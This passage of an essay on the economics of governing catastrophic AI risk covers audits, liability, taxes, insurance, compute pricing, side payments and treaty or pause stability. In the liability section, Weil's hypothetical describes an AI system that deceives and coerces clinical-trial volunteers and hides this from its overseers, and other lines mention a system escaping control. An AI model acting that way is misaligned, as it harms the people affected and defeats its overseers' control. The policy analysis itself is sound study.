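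The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their external auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

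Companies that want to keep racing have good reason to accept audits and avoid a speed limit. But the accord would also make sense to a government that thought the main problem was that companies misunderstand their own systems. Audits can correct a company's estimate of the danger, though they don't make the company count losses that fall on others.

Companies may also want audits in order to reassure customers, which is one of the text's stated aims. If so, the audits are likely to be most thorough about failures that customers would notice. Published audit results could help test this by showing whether auditors examined risks to the whole world or mainly the reliability of commercial products.

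### Cooperation between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the danger but have not agreed to slow AI development. After the September summit, both announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

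Before the meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing models before release. Afterwards, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Meanwhile, the contest over computing power became more intense. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. (Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.)

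Rival states should find it easiest to cooperate where cooperation doesn't affect who wins the AI race. Warning each other about accidents protects both countries without weakening either one's position, while sharing chips or slowing research could change the outcome. Their conduct so far fits this pattern, but ordinary diplomacy would produce much the same result, because governments often start with easy agreements.

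Restricting a rival's chips may reduce the risk of disaster by widening the leader's lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, widening the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the risk from 60% to 40% if the laggard's enmity stays at 0.5. But if the restrictions also raised China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would return to 60%. A wider lead reduces risk only if the leader uses it to take more care, and Trump has said he doesn't want to slow down.

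Xi has called for stronger cooperation to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control. His call could reflect a lower risk tolerance or a higher estimate of the danger. It could also be strategic, since a country that is behind gains when the leader slows down. His statements would be better evidence of caution if China accepted limits on its own development that the United States could verify.

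### Inferring tolerance from conduct

Suppose one government thinks the risk is 0.5% and would accept 1%, while another thinks it is 5% and would accept 10%. Both would refuse to slow AI. But if an accident convinced each that the risk was 2 percentage points higher, the first would stop and the second would continue. Reactions to shared news can therefore reveal more than a single decision, if both governments learn the same thing from the news. AI companies often have private information about their systems, so outsiders can rarely be sure that everyone has learned the same thing.

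A pause also doesn't show that the risk had risen above the company's limit. A company that would accept a 10% risk might still pause at 3% if two weeks of cheap repairs could bring it down to 1%. When the company resumes, outsiders learn only that it no longer thought further delay was worthwhile.

American officials published separate estimates of the damage carbon dioxide does to the world and to Americans, so anyone could see how much harm they expected and how much of it they chose to count. The closest equivalent for AI may be the regular Risk Reports that Anthropic's policy now requires, which must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits to the world justify it. If Anthropic estimated a 3% risk of catastrophe in such a report and went ahead, outsiders who believed the estimate would know that the company tolerated a risk of at least 3% in those circumstances. But a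 company that expects readers to use its estimate this way has a reason to report a lower one.

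## Taxes, liability and insurance

If AI companies published honest estimates of the risks they were running, governments could tax those risks. A Pigouvian tax equals the marginal harm that an action does to others, so a company that has to pay it will take everyone's losses into account, even if it cares only about profit.

For a catastrophe that may never happen, the harm is an expected loss. If a decision raises the probability of catastrophe by Δ*p*, and a catastrophe would cost other people *L*, the tax is:

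$$T = \Delta p \times L$$

Suppose a training run raises the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. Valuing 8 billion lives at $1 million each gives a loss of $8 quadrillion, so a tax equal to the expected loss would be $800 billion. A company that expected to earn $50 billion from the run would cancel it or make it safer. Halving the added risk would save $400 billion in tax, so the company would look for safety measures that no regulator had thought of.

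A government that counted only 4% of the harm would charge $32 billion, and the company would pay and still make $18 billion. A national tax therefore reduces a company's risk-taking only to the level that is best for the country, though that can still be a large reduction. If the government valued its own citizens' lives at $10 million each, as American agencies do, the charge would be $320 billion and the company would cancel.

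A national tax can achieve more when the company would accept much more risk than its country would. The $1 trillion company in the earlier example would accept a 20% risk, while its country would accept 3.2% and the world 2%, so a national tax could close most of the gap between the company's level and the world's. But if the country counted only 4% of the world's harm, it would also accept 20% and have no reason to tax the company.

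Like full liability, a tax on all the harm to others can make a company too cautious. In terms of the basic model's benefit share *b*, harm share *h* and world loss *D*, the tax per unit of probability that leads an actor to the globally optimal risk is:

$$T^* = (b-h)D$$

With *b* at 0.4, *h* at 0.04 and *D* at 100, the best tax is 36, although the harm to others is 96. On the square-root curve used earlier, a tax of 96 would cut the actor's risk from 9% to 0.014%, which is below the optimum of 0.09%. The world would lose about 0.03 units of gain from this overcharge, much less than the 7.29 it loses with no tax.

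### Liability and near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that AI risk is harder to tax than carbon. Scientists can estimate how much a tonne of carbon dioxide adds to global warming, but nobody can say precisely how much danger a training run or other decision adds. Harm from AI is often easier to trace, however, because victims can link it to a particular system and the company behind it, while a flood victim can hardly trace the damage to one power station. Weil therefore prefers liability, which makes the company pay after the harm occurs. If AI also brings benefits that the company doesn't collect, he would subsidise those separately instead of excusing the company from paying for harm.

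Under ordinary American law, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. They must name a precaution that would have prevented the injury, and "don't build the system" doesn't count, according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbour has to compensate you, however good the cage was, because the law treats keeping a tiger as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI the same way.

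After human extinction, no one would be left to sue, hear the case or pay. A catastrophe that people survived could still cause damages many times greater than the company could pay, which is the judgment-proof problem. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Even a company that paid in full for every smaller accident would therefore take too much risk.

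His solution is to collect the money after a near miss. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The drug injures 100 people, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

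This award makes the company pay for the whole danger only if a dangerous system is certain to produce a near miss. If only one in ten dangerous systems produced one, the company would pay $200 million on average for a risk that costs the world $2 billion. A court could multiply the award by ten, but a company that couldn't pay $20 billion would be judgment-proof again. Weil accepts that his proposal works poorly if warning shots are rare.

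Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without preventing the large ones. Better checks on clinical trials would prevent this lawsuit, but the same system could still cause a catastrophe somewhere else. Weil would make the award depend on how closely the small harm is connected to the large one. That is sensible, but the court would also have to estimate how close the connection is.

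The proposal would also require a change in the law. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award amounts many times larger than the victims' losses. In the example, the punitive damages are 200 times larger than the losses. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but he would rather have legislatures do it, since they can warn companies before the first case arises.

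Liability can make a company take into account the harm its own systems do, but even the strictest liability would not cover the harm it causes by pushing rivals to move faster. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and the extra competition leads OpenAI to take less care and release a system that does harm. No court would plausibly hold Meta responsible for that harm.

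### Insurance and deposits

Weil would also require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A company would start paying for risk as soon as it trained or deployed a system with such capabilities, even if no near miss followed. An insurer might also be more cautious than an executive who believes in the product. Weil's framework still consisted of strict liability, punitive damages and mandatory insurance when he spoke at Harvard College (2026) in February.

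Insurance premiums reflect only what the insurer might have to pay, which can be far less than the harm an AI system might cause. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of harm, and the policy covers up to $50 billion. A fair premium would be about $500 million, while the expected harm is $1 trillion. Premiums would come closer to the expected harm if insurers also had to cover large awards after near misses, but then many of them might refuse to sell the policy. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reports that major insurers have already tried to exclude AI from ordinary corporate policies. If nobody would insure a system, and investors wouldn't put up the money instead, compulsory insurance would in effect ban the company from deploying it.

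The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American nuclear operators buy insurance but capped their liability, so the public bears the risk of any damage above the cap. Weil thinks a similar cap would be a mistake for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so AI companies need a reason to keep looking for a way.

Tan's model of a race between two countries gives an exact figure for how much liability is enough. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the leader deploys once the prize exceeds a threshold. Suppose it must also pay a private liability ℓ if its system proves unsafe. With *I* again the cost of deployment and *π* the chance of safety, the threshold becomes:

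$$V = \frac{I+(1-\pi)\ell}{\pi}$$

With a cost of 1 and a 90% chance of safety, the threshold is about 1.1 with no liability, 2.2 with a liability of 10, and 3.3 with a liability of 20. A planner acting for both countries would also choose 3.3. Each country would lose 10 in a catastrophe, and the liability has to equal their combined loss to match the planner's threshold, because the leader's own loss cancels out of its decision.

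Because nobody could collect after extinction, the leader would hand over the money before deploying, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. It would forfeit the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if no disaster followed. Under the formula, however, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. The deposit would in effect be a penalty for skipping certification, so its effectiveness would be limited by how well certifiers could recognise a dangerous system.

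No company or country could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan acknowledges. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold, but a leader that expected to dominate the world might think any sum worth paying.

### Taxing adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman derive a tax on using a new technology before anyone knows whether it has a dangerous flaw. For each sector of the economy, the yearly tax is:

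$$\tau = \mu\lambda\eta\,\frac{(\delta-\gamma)Q}{\rho-g}$$

Here *μ* is the probability that the flaw exists, *λ* is the yearly chance that an existing flaw comes to light, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't then switch back. The fraction is the lasting damage the firm would do to others. It equals society's damage *δ* minus the part *γ* that the firm bears, multiplied by the technology's quality *Q*, with future years discounted at *ρ* and damage growing at *g*.

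In the earlier example, the chance of a flaw, *μ*, was 20%, *λ* was 10%, *η* was 50% and the lasting damage was 300 units. If the firm bears 100 of those units, the tax on the other 200 is 20% × 10% × 50% × 200, or 2 units a year. The firm would gain 2 units a year by adopting the technology, but it would pay 2 in tax and expect to lose 1 from its own share of the damage, so it waits. After five years without a disaster, the chance of a flaw has fallen to about 13%. The tax is then 1.3 and the firm's own expected loss is about 0.65, which together are less than its gain of 2, so it adopts the technology just when society would want it to.

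The tax can rise even as people become more confident that the technology is safe, because a more capable technology can do more damage. In the long run, the tax disappears only if hidden flaws come to light faster than the technology improves (*λ* > *g*).

Setting a different tax for every sector takes a lot of information, but a uniform tax can keep out the wrong firms. Suppose social media companies would bear only 50 units of damage from a flaw that costs society 400, perhaps because disinformation is profitable, while hospitals would bear 100 of the 150 units of damage in their sector. With the same probabilities and a gain of 2 units a year, hospitals should adopt the technology and social media companies shouldn't. Keeping the social media companies out would take a tax of 1.5, but any tax above 1 keeps the hospitals out. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can always improve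 on having no policy by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a certain date and leaving the others free to adopt it.

These remedies suit harms that come from using AI in a particular industry. If a system could escape control during training, a tax on hospitals that adopt it would come too late to prevent this.

### Testing before release

A developer that underestimates the chance of harm will also underestimate the damages it should expect to pay. Suppose a system would earn its developer $5 billion but might do $100 billion of harm to others. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 10%, and the developer thinks it is 1%. If the developer is liable for all the harm, it expects to pay $1 billion, so it releases the system even though the regulator expects $10 billion of harm.

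Charging the $10 billion in advance would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that an advance tax can't produce the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects a test to go well and lead to a profitable release, so it wants to test on more people than the regulator wants. The tax needed to correct this depends on what the developer privately believes, and developers can lower their tax by pretending to be more worried than they are.

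A regulator can avoid guessing at the developer's beliefs by limiting how many people may use the system in a trial, then approving or withdrawing it based on the results. In the model, this produces the best outcome for society, however optimistic the developer is. Unlike liability, it also works if the company couldn't pay for the damage. Companies sometimes run limited trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues mention Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

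Outcomes in the model are judged by the regulator's beliefs, so it can't show what happens when the regulator is wrong. It also assumes that fewer users means less harm and that a developer can withdraw a system after releasing it. If release is irreversible, the best policy in the model is to permit or forbid each system based on what is already known. Even a trial with a thousand users counts as irreversible if the system might escape from it.

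*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) is more favourable to liability, finding that in many scenarios it outperforms restrictions imposed in advance. This need not conflict with the result from Guerreiro and colleagues, who say that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators, broadly agree with them about the danger, and can pay for the harm. For a catastrophe, at least the last condition fails.

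### The price of computing power

Governments could tax or subsidise computing power, which is much easier to measure than risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) simulates developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. When computing power costs more, developers buy less for both purposes, so it isn't obvious whether risk should rise or fall.

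The answer depends on how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe. Suppose a developer quadruples its compute for both purposes. Under typical settings in the model, performance doubles, and the extra safety work by itself would double the odds of avoiding a disaster. But greater performance also reduces those odds. If doubling performance divides them by 2.8, they fall by 29% overall, and a tax on compute makes AI safer. If it divides them by only 1.4, they rise by 41%, and the same tax makes AI more dangerous. In general, where safety odds grow as safety compute to the power *α*, performance grows as its own compute to the power *β*, and safety odds fall as performance to the power *θ*, dearer compute helps identical developers become safer only if:

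$$\theta > \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so nobody knows which side of this line real systems are on.

Governments could also give one developer cheaper compute. A large enough subsidy makes the risk as small as you like, because rivals can no longer compete and the winner can afford to be careful. A modest subsidy can do harm. If a government helps a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the rival may cut corners to keep up, and the risk often rises. Helping the careful developer is more reliable when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. (These are patterns from many numerical runs, not proofs.)

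All these subsidies lower the price of compute for any purpose. Subsidizing only safety research would be better targeted, but the same chips can be used for safety research or to improve performance, so a developer could use the subsidy to free up its own chips for performance.

### When a cap is better than a tax

A government can tax a dangerous activity or cap its quantity. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared the two for a regulator that doesn't know firms' costs. A tax fixes what firms pay per unit but leaves the quantity uncertain, while a cap fixes the quantity but leaves firms' costs uncertain. A cap is better if the harm from each extra unit rises steeply with quantity while firms' marginal costs change little, because a small error in the tax then causes a large and dangerous change in quantity.

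Suppose a company values its next unit of compute at either 120 or 160, minus the number of units it already has, and the regulator doesn't know which. If every unit does 40 of harm to others, a tax of 40 per unit leads the company to stop at the right amount in either case, 80 or 120 units, while a cap of 100 is wrong in both. But if compute is harmless up to 100 units and disastrous beyond that, a cap of 100 is right in both cases. A tax of 40 would allow a disaster in the 160 case. A tax of 60 would prevent it, but in the 120 case the company would stop at 60 units and forgo 40 safe ones.

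If regulators could measure the probability of catastrophe, Weitzman's comparison of taxes and caps would favour taxing it, since each extra 0.01 percentage points adds the same $800 billion of expected harm. In practice they would have to tax or cap a proxy such as compute, and the danger may rise sharply once compute passes some threshold. A cap makes most sense when regulators know roughly where that threshold is. If it could be almost anywhere, each extra unit of compute adds about the same small risk, so a tax again looks better.

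Racing strengthens the case for a cap on everyone's speed. Ordinarily, a company's willingness to pay an $800 billion tax shows that its project is worth at least that much. In a race, much of what the winner gains comes from its rivals, so a company might pay the tax even if its project was worth very little to the world. The tax would have to cover the rivals' losses as well as the danger. Setting a cap doesn't require knowing how much each company wants to win.

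### Measurement, relocation and lobbying

Critics object that a tax or a punitive award would depend on a probability nobody can measure. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times that of the best forecasters, so a tax based on the specialists' estimate would be about eight times as large. Weil replies that every safety rule rests on some estimate of the danger, even if unstated, and that a jury looking at a system that has already failed knows more than a regulator did beforehand. This answers those who prefer ordinary regulation to liability, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate, and an award that is wrong by a factor of eight will still mislead companies about how careful to be.

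Taxing something measurable, such as electricity use, avoids arguments over how much risk a company creates, but it weakens the incentive to reduce that risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) points out that utilities already record how much electricity data centres use. But a careful company and a reckless one that use the same amount of electricity would pay the same tax, so neither could lower its tax by being more careful.

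A company could also avoid the tax by moving abroad. If moving costs $20 billion and the tax is $32 billion, the company would save $12 billion by going to a country without the tax. The country it left would lose the revenue and its power over the company, and its citizens would face at least as much danger as before. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may look for countries with low taxes and move their computing offshore.

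Governments can tax sales to their own residents, which a company can't escape by moving its data centres, and can require insurance as a condition of access to their market. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's liability judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. None of these measures would affect a foreign government that builds AI for its own use. Weil adds that liability also starts to fail if a country nationalises its AI companies.

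Lobbying is a harder problem. A company facing a $32 billion tax could profitably spend billions to weaken it. Liability may be less exposed to lobbying, because judges and juries decide each case separately, but a legislature can still limit it, as Congress did for nuclear power. Caps and tests are exposed too, since a company can press for a generous cap or a lenient examiner. Faivre and Cen think the independent audits already established in tax systems offer some protection. They add that Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority, whereas many other laws need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster. A tax is therefore easier to enact, but the next majority can also repeal it more easily.

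The AI taxes that American politicians have proposed have mostly had aims other than reducing risk. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in shares, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental protection, with contributions from technology firms. Such measures could spread AI's gains more widely, but they give a company no new reason to be careful if it owes the same amount however much risk it takes.

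Virginia's lawmakers have gone further and approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. The tax raises the price of computing power, which could make AI either safer or more dangerous, by the reasoning of Jensen and colleagues. The European Union relies more on restricting what companies may do. Its AI Act bans some uses and provides for supervised trials before release, an approach that Guerreiro and colleagues consider close to the best policy in their model.

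## Side payments and treaties

A government cannot tax AI development in another country, but it can offer to pay that country to take less risk. The economist Ronald Coase explained why such deals can work in 1960. If an action harms other people more than it benefits the person who does it, the victims can afford to pay that person to stop, and both sides end up better off.

In the basic model's example, the builder captures 40% of the benefits and counts 4% of the harm, so it chooses a 9% risk when 0.09% would be best for the world. If it cut the risk to that level, the builder would lose 0.65 units of benefit and avoid 0.36 units of expected harm, for a net loss of about 0.29. The rest of the world would lose 0.97 units of benefit and avoid 8.55 units of expected harm, for a net gain of about 7.58. Both would therefore be better off if the rest of the world paid the builder any amount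 between 0.29 and 7.58 to cut the risk.

Under Coase's argument, the risk ends up at 0.09% whoever has the legal right to decide, and the law determines only who pays whom. If the rest of the world could insist on 0.09%, the builder would have to buy permission to go up to 9%. It would offer at most 0.29, but the others would lose 7.58, so they would refuse.

### What blocks the deal

Each country that benefits from the deal would rather the others paid for it. If the rest of the world consisted of 96 equal countries, each would gain only 0.08 from the builder's restraint, so none would pay 0.29 alone. Real countries are less equal. If the builder is American, China and India would each gain about 1.3, enough for either to buy the whole reduction at the lowest price. But each would prefer the other to pay, and China might refuse on principle to subsidise an American rival.

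The payers also have to believe in the danger. If they think it is only a tenth as great as in the example, they expect the deal to spare them 0.86 units of harm but take away 0.97 units of benefit, so they won't pay anything. A sceptical builder is less of an obstacle, because even one that thought the danger was zero would accept a payment of 0.65 units, a small part of what the others would gain if the danger were real.

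Getting both sides to keep the bargain is harder. The builder could take the money and carry on in secret, and the payers could stop paying once the builder had dismantled its project. Yearly instalments limit how much money either side can lose, but a refund would not help the payers if the builder had used the time to gain a permanent military advantage. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that Coase's solution needs a third party to enforce the bargain, and that nobody can do this effectively for agreements between countries.

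Payments also reward whoever looks most dangerous. A country that never intended to build advanced AI could start a project just to be paid to cancel it. If 26 countries were each paid 0.29 to do this, they would use up the whole 7.58. The payers could announce that they won't pay anyone who starts after a certain date, but they would be tempted to break this rule if a late starter turned out to be a real threat.

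### Paying with AI instead of money

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to attract countries to a treaty by sharing AI technology or by pooling money and talent in a joint laboratory. It notes that sharing may also appeal to the leading countries if it increases their share of the world market. Sharing suits countries behind the frontier best, because they could give up their own projects and still get benefits of AI such as medicines and software. The leader already has the AI, so others would have to offer it something else, such as money or access to their markets.

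A promise to share the benefits could also make the builder more careful. If it had to give away all but 4% of the benefits, its share of the benefits would equal its share of the harm, and it would choose a risk of 0.09% out of self-interest. It would want about 0.36 in compensation, while everyone else would gain more than 7.6. The others would then need to check only that it shared the benefits, which is easier than measuring its risk. But the builder would have to keep its promise after succeeding, when it might be powerful enough to break it.

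Treaties have used technology as a side payment before. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* explains that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, requires richer countries to transfer the best safe substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals to developing countries on favourable terms. Those substitutes reduced the danger wherever they were used, but sharing AI could increase it if the recipient learns how to build a dangerous system of its own. Letting a country use a medical system that runs on the builder's computers gives it much less help with building such a system than sending it chips or model weights.

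### Why countries leave treaties that would benefit them

Nobody can force a country to sign a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if each member prefers staying to leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) called such treaties self-enforcing and found, using two models, that they achieve little when many countries share the resource the treaty is meant to protect.

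Suppose ten identical countries each decide how much safety work to do. Each unit of work is worth 1 to every country, whoever does it, and doing *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. A country acting alone does 1 unit. Treaty members do whatever is best for the members as a group, so each does as many units as there are members.

| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to one that leaves while the others stay |
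|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

A treaty of all ten countries would raise everyone's payoff from 9.5 to 50, but any one country could get 81.5 by leaving and benefiting from the work of the other nine. Countries keep leaving until only three remain. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) uses similar assumptions for climate change and also finds that only groups of two or three countries are stable, regardless of how many countries there are or how much damage emissions do.

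The nine couldn't believably threaten to abandon the treaty if anyone left, because they would get 9.5 each by abandoning it and 41.5 each by continuing without the deserter. This is why Barrett concludes that cooperation is often harder when it would bring larger gains. Deterring free riding takes harsher punishment when the gain from it is larger, and harsh punishments usually hurt the countries that impose them.

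Countries can avoid the problem by signing a treaty that requires very little of them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and cut emissions substantially, all at the same time. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but was about 30% above its target in 2005. Nearly every country belongs to the earlier framework convention on climate change, and compliance is perfect, because it doesn't require anyone to cut emissions. Wide membership in an AI treaty would therefore be weak evidence that it had reduced the risk.

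### Trade penalties

The Montreal Protocol did better, with 163 ratifications by 1997, according to the OECD. Its members agreed to restrict trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out. Once enough countries had joined, an outsider lost more by missing that trade than it saved by avoiding the controls.

The threat to restrict trade was believable because the members had their own reason to carry it out. Without trade restrictions, factories making the chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty, undoing much of the members' work. When Russia later seemed likely to break its commitments, the other members threatened to restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that the threat worked.

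Rich members of the Montreal Protocol also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying. Barrett thinks side payments have almost no effect on their own, though these are sometimes taken as proof that such payments can rescue a treaty. They replaced the problem of getting rich countries to cut their own emissions with the problem of getting them to pay poorer countries to cut theirs. But the payments did bring in countries that had little to gain from the controls, and made it fair to threaten those countries with trade penalties if they refused.

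Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. With a carbon price of $25 a ton and a 2% tariff, he estimates that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out if every other country joined. Its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to other countries, so the penalty is roughly in proportion to the harm. Members gain from a low tariff, partly because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep customers, so members would be willing to impose it.

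Nordhaus is wary of side payments, apart from help for poor countries. Suppose three countries gain 300 by cooperating and take 100 each. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Two countries can upset any other division in the same way, so the three may never settle on one. This is a good objection to dividing the gains among many countries, but it applies less to a deal between two powers, because the deal includes no third country for either to side with.

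*International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a similar club for AI, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement whose members would respond to a dangerous project first with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go further to disrupt the project if those failed.

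Trade penalties might keep small countries from building dangerous AI, but they would probably be too weak to stop a leading power. If AI added 1% to a $30 trillion economy, the gain would be $300 billion a year, 30 times the penalty Nordhaus calculated for the United States. Cutting off a country's supply of advanced chips would hurt more, though it would also encourage that country to make its own.

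### Fewer countries, but a bigger reward for cheating

Very few countries can build the most advanced AI systems, which gives an AI treaty a large advantage over a climate treaty. In the ten-country example, a treaty between two or three countries was stable. Barrett adds that two countries that deal with each other repeatedly can sustain full cooperation through reciprocity, but three or more may not be able to if they can renegotiate. Two powers may restrain themselves even without a treaty, as in some of the race models, but a treaty could add agreed limits and inspections.

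Cheating is more tempting under an AI treaty than under a climate treaty. A country that secretly develops more powerful AI might gain a lead that makes punishment impossible, whereas one that secretly burns more coal saves some money and can be punished later. The other countries therefore have to discover an AI project and respond before it succeeds.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would currently need the largest data centres, filled with recognisable chips, so other countries could distinguish it from civilian AI. Telling them apart would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests acting early, for example by tracking the location of all AI chips and banning data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

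A country can also leave openly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty in which the NATO countries and China limit the compute used to train any one system. He expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Because a country outside the treaty might acquire enough chips to catch up, he would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, a shorter period than most treaties require. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the members unable to stay ahead.

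Members would also have to agree on when AI had become safe enough to lift the limit. They could ask a council of experts, but Finke points out that a government might reject the council's estimate of the risk, or be worried about unemployment when the experts were assessing the risk of extinction. He proposes a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit. None of the eight arms-control and environmental agreements he examined specifies conditions for ending it for all members.

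### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how long two rival countries would keep to a verified pause. During the pause, both stop trying to make their AI more capable but continue safety research. One country, the follower, starts six months behind the leader.

While the leader advances, the follower gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy and has to rely on its own slower research. A follower that cheated from the first day would therefore need 12 months to catch up, not six. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time it needs to restart its programme.

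The gap between the two countries stays the same during the pause, but compute keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower starts to cheat, the more compute it has and the faster it catches up. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts two years in.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the rival restarts and both get 1. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

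As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32%. At the start of the pause, they need to find a secret programme at a rate of about 0.03 a month, which costs each country 0.86. After two years, they need a rate of about 0.07 a month, which costs each country 1.8. Neither country would pay this much, because each gains only 1.5 by pausing instead of racing.

If *C* is the payoff from a pause, *R* from a race and *T* from successful cheating, *w* is the response window in months, and *η* is the cost of monitoring per unit, both countries will support the pause only if:

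$$\frac{1}{w}\ln\frac{T-R}{C-R} \;\le\; \frac{C-R}{\eta}$$

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most each country will pay for. When *η* is 27, the window must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that minimum after 18.9 months.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would support the pause |
|---|---|
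| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises its value to each country from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less to gain by cheating and will pay more for monitoring. The calculation ends at month 31.8, but the pause doesn't fail then. Gan assumes that the pause is due to end after 36 months, and by month 31.8 a cheating follower could no longer catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

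Agreements are harder to make with an evenly matched rival. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least begin a pause.

A plan from the AI Futures Project would have the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's baseline numbers, the two countries would stop supporting the pause well before the end of its second year. In the model, they could prevent this by also freezing their compute, though in practice better algorithms could still shorten the follower's catch-up time.

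The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration and the results are very sensitive to them. The game assumes a 40% risk of catastrophe if both countries race. With the risks from Gan's main scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk, the countries would support the pause only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so the threat of restarting would not deter the follower. In a milder scenario with a 28% risk, the countries would support the pause for only the first few days.

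The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that the leader suffers a serious loss as soon as the follower overtakes it. In the main example, a leader that waited for the scheduled restart would still finish first. If a temporary lead didn't matter, the follower would have no reason to cheat and the clock would matter much less. The leader might cheat too. Gan fixes the follower's response window at 12 months, but if the window also shrinks as compute grows, the last month of support could fall from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

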